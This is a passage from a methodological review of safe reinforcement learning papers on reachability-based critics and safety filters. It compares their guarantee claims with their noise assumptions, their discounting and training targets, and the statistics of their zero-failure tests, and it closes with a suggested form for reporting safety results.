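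| Paper | Wording | Dynamics in the theory | What the critic learns from | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues | "explore without the risk of making harmful mistakes" | No theorem for the full method | Quantiles of a discounted margin and of a discounted reward | Mistakes during exploration on two simulated systems |
| *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* | "upper bound of future constraint violation under disturbances" | Worst disturbance in a set | Recorded next states | Ten training seeds in simulation, one comparison on a real car |
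| Kim and Kim | "preserves safety" | No noise | Single recorded steps | Comparison with an exact solution, failures during training |
| *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* | "semantically exact connection" | No noise | Short simulated runs from a known model | Comparison with reference solutions on two small systems |
| Solanki and colleagues | "preserves reachability-based safety semantics" | No noise | A discounted sum of costs | Comparison with a reference solution on a classical benchmark |
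| Simsir and colleagues | "rather than as a safety certificate" | Random | Discounted failure probability | Reward and cost on ten tasks, six training runs each |

### Noise-free theorems and noisy systems

Solanki and colleagues begin their introduction with safety in "uncertain and adversarial environments", but their theorems concern a deterministic system. They use the opening to explain why the topic matters and make no claim there about noise. A reader could still assume that the theorems hold in such environments.

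Their method would handle noise better than most because its objective is a sum, so sampled targets would average to the correct expected cost. That cost is negative whenever the system has a positive probability of spending time in failure, so its sign would show whether the system is safe with probability 1. However, no state passes that test if Gaussian noise acts directly on the state.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues chose a reachability critic partly because a sum of costs lets good steps offset bad ones. They write that the reachability approach guarantees that every state in an episode stays within the limit. The critic comes from reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, which Ganai and colleagues list as deterministic. The safety policy in the experiments draws its actions at random, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Elsewhere, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues say that a theoretical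 result would need strong assumptions and a nearly perfect safety policy, and they present their evidence as empirical.

Kim and Kim tested their filter on a one-legged hopping robot, whose abrupt contacts with the ground violate the theory's assumptions. They conclude from its good performance that the assumptions are "practically valid", but the result shows instead that the method can work when the assumptions fail. After training, the filter could not find an action that met its own condition in 0.23 per cent of a million calls on the hopper. This never happened on the other three systems. Kim and Kim rightly call this count a diagnostic, since it measures whether the filter can satisfy its learned condition, not whether the robot stays safe.

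### Averages and discounted values under other names

In a caption, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues call the number that controls switching a "level of confidence" in the safety policy. The number combines a count of steps with an average of the lowest margin quantiles, and neither is a probability.

They also derive a correct way to get a probability from quantiles. If the quantile at the 2 per cent level lies at or below the failure limit, the probability of failure is at least 2 per cent. Averaging the quantiles can hide this risk. Suppose a network's three lowest quantiles, at the 2, 6 and 10 per cent levels, are margins of −0.05, 0.25 and 0.3. Their average is 0.17, which is above the program's threshold of 0.1, so it triggers no alarm. Counting the quantiles at or below zero would have shown a failure probability of at least 2 per cent.

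A discounted probability is easier to mistake for an ordinary one, because both lie between 0 and 1. Ganai and colleagues define the critic in their method, RESPO, as "the likelihood that a state is infeasible", meaning the probability of an eventual violation. They then add a discount for training but keep the name and symbol. RESPO's constraint requires zero future cost with a probability of one minus the critic's value. At γ = 0.99, a certain failure 100 steps away again has a value of 0.37, so the constraint would require a safe run with probability 0.63 from a state where no run is safe.

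Simsir and colleagues write that their critic's value "should not be interpreted as an undiscounted violation probability". They add that the critic learns from stored experience, much of it produced by older policies. Suppose the stored experience includes 100 visits to a state, and 20 of them, all under older policies, led immediately to a violation. The critic learns a value of about 0.2 even if the current policy never causes a violation there. If the current policy caused violations there more often than the older ones, the value would be too low.

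Simsir and colleagues accept this error deliberately because old data preserve examples of failures that become rare as the policy improves. Their tests also allow an average cost of 25 per episode, and each unsafe step adds 1, so a policy can stay within the limit and still enter a hazard in every episode.

### Worst-case definitions and sampled targets

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* has the widest gap between definition and training. The paper defines a state as safe if some control keeps the car safe against every allowed disturbance, so its theoretical equation takes the most harmful disturbance at each step. It also proves that this update is a contraction.

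The training target uses the one next state in each record and doesn't search over disturbances, so the critic averages over the disturbances that occurred. Suppose a car has a margin of 0.3, and a manoeuvre keeps it there nine times out of ten. On the tenth, the car meets a slicker patch of road and its margin falls to −1. The averaged target is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17, which is positive, so the learned safe set includes this state even though the worst-case set excludes it. The critic adds no penalty to the controller's training anywhere in the learned set, so it doesn't penalise this manoeuvre, which fails one time in ten.

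The treatment of actions biases the learned value in the opposite direction. The method estimates the value of the best recorded action with a weighted average that gives better-than-average actions four times the weight of worse ones. If two equally common actions have values of 1 and −1, the estimate is 0.6, while the true maximum is 1. Because the method underestimates the best action and overestimates safety under disturbances, the net error could have either sign, so the learned value isn't an upper bound on future violations.

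The paper also divides the collision margin and the stability margin by separate scaling factors, and notes that this keeps each boundary at zero. The scaling therefore doesn't affect the sign of a worst-case value, but it can change the sign of an average.

Training against an adversary comes closer to the worst-case definition, but the adversary is itself a learned policy. Ganai and colleagues describe ISAACS, which trains a controller and an adversary together, as a way to get a policy "resilient to the worst-case disturbance at each step". Their equation for it averages over actions and disturbances drawn from the two learned policies. They add that the learned controllers have no intrinsic safety guarantee.

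The guarantee in ISAACS comes from a separate calculation that runs while the robot operates. For each proposed action, the program approximates the dynamics near the predicted path by a linear system. It then checks whether a simple tracking controller can keep the robot safe for a fixed number of steps under any allowed disturbance. If the check fails, the robot falls back on the last path that passed it or on the learned safety controller. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the linear approximation and on the disturbance bounds, and it covers only the steps checked.

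### What varied between the test runs

Papers don't always make clear what their failure rates are averaged over. In its column for noise and disturbances, the survey lists "Unseen/Random Environment" for a 2022 method by Hsu and others. They trained a four-legged robot in simulation, fine-tuned it in laboratory environments and used a statistical method called PAC-Bayes to certify how well it would generalize. Such a certificate covers average performance across new environments of the same kind, so it doesn't give the failure rate in any one building.

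Random seeds cause a similar confusion. A seed usually fixes the random choices in a training run, so results from ten seeds describe ten controllers. The standard deviations that Simsir and colleagues report across six seeds show how reliably their training method works, not how often any one controller would fail.

The 12 cart runs of Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues shared only four safety policies, which largely determined the number of mistakes, so the runs provide much less evidence than 12 independent runs would. The team used several policies to avoid picking a lucky one.

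### What zero failures can show

If a controller fails each run independently with probability p, it completes n runs without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n runs succeed, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05, which is close to 3/n for large n.

| Independent runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
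| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Zero failures in 1,500 runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.2 per cent, or one run in 500. At that rate, a robot doing ten-second tasks back to back would have about an even chance of failing at least once in an hour. The 0.2 per cent limit applies only to the tested conditions, including the noise, starting states and run length.

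The calculation also assumes that all the runs came from one controller. Rao and colleagues' 1,500 test episodes came from five controllers, with 300 episodes each, so even if a controller has no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 per cent. And even if all five controllers turn out well, up to 45 per cent of future training runs could produce a bad controller.

In the collision-avoidance paper, all three methods had a collision-free rate of 100 per cent over ten seeds. If each seed contributed one run, as the rounded percentages suggest, a collision rate of 26 per cent remains possible for each method. The test on the real car was a single comparison at about 15 metres per second on a slippery surface, in which the new controller kept larger margins and reduced the peak sideways speed from 1.24 to 0.67 metres per second. This is useful evidence that the controller works on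 a real car, but one comparison gives almost no information about how often it would crash.

With the strictest switching thresholds, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues saw no mistakes in 12 runs of 500,000 steps on the cart. Episodes last at most 500 steps, so the runs contain at least 12,000 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the failure rate is below 0.025 per cent per episode, with 95 per cent confidence. But if the safety policy determines whether mistakes happen, the sample is only four policies, and at the same confidence level up to 53 per cent of newly trained safety policies could still lead to mistakes.

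Choosing the best result after the test weakens the evidence further. If each of four settings has a 20 per cent chance of showing no failures by luck, the chance that at least one does is 59 per cent. A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing the setting before testing it on fresh runs.

### What the authors can fairly claim

A theorem about an exact solution still holds when the accompanying experiment uses a neural network. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* clearly separates what it proves about its equation from what it claims for the network. It proves that the equation has a unique solution with the correct sign, and that finer and finer discretizations approach that solution. It warns that fitting a network after each update may destroy the contraction, and leaves open whether the learned values converge. The phrase "semantically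 exact" is accurate for the equation, and the paper doesn't apply it to the network. It leaves disturbances and random dynamics to future work.

Even so, an exact sign can be hard to learn. This formulation multiplies later margins by a factor that shrinks towards zero. Over an infinite horizon, every state that can stay safe for ever therefore has a value of exactly zero, while unsafe states have negative values. With the paper's discount rate of 1 per second, an unavoidable failure with a margin of −0.1 ten seconds from now has a value of about −0.000005, which a tiny network error would hide. The learned boundary closely matched the reference in the paper's test, where a car with a limited turning rate had to avoid a fixed obstacle. But states in that test are unsafe only near the obstacle, so it doesn't include such distant failures.

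Kim and Kim's abstract goes a little further than their theorems when it states that the critic converges to the exact value and its derivative "in the exact setting". The theorems show that the updates for the value and the derivative are each a contraction when the other estimate is fixed. Two such updates can still diverge when both estimates change. For example, the updates x → 0.9x + 0.2y and y → 0.2x + 0.9y each converge if the other number is fixed, but when applied simultaneously from x = y = 1, they increase both numbers by 10 per cent per round. Kim and Kim's experiment does support convergence in practice. For a point that accelerates along a line, the learned values and derivatives agreed with the exact ones at four sampling intervals.

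A critic can also be useful without certifying anything. The collision-avoidance paper trained a second controller with the present margin in place of the learned value. The second controller reached the goal in seven of ten runs, and the full method did so in all ten. This is weak evidence, since three failures scattered at random over the 20 runs would all fall to the second controller about one time in ten. Simsir and colleagues made a similar comparison on a navigation task for a simulated car, where replacing the discounted failure probability with an ordinary cost critic lowered the reward and increased violations. Such results justify training with a value, whatever it measures, provided that someone tests the finished controller separately.

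### A short form for reporting safety results

Most of these misunderstandings arise because a claim leaves out one of seven facts. Suppose a team writes, "Our safety critic guarantees safe flight in windy conditions." The form below, filled in with invented figures, shows what the team would have to add.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Noise model | Gusts drawn independently each second from one warehouse's wind records |
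| Horizon | 600 steps of one second |
| Discount | None; the critic receives the number of remaining steps |
| Quantity estimated | Probability of finishing the flight without a failure |
| Policy | One fallback controller, unchanged since before the test |
| Error | Of the flights scored between 0.98 and 0.99, 1.4 per cent failed |
| Test | 1,500 simulated flights from randomly chosen states scored above 0.999, with no failures |

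The team could then write: "In simulation, with gusts drawn from one warehouse's wind records, our fallback controller completed all 1,500 ten-minute flights from states that the critic scored above 0.999. At 95 per cent confidence, its failure rate on such flights is below 0.2 per cent. The test was too small to confirm the critic's estimate of less than 0.1 per cent, and it did not cover stronger gusts or other buildings."
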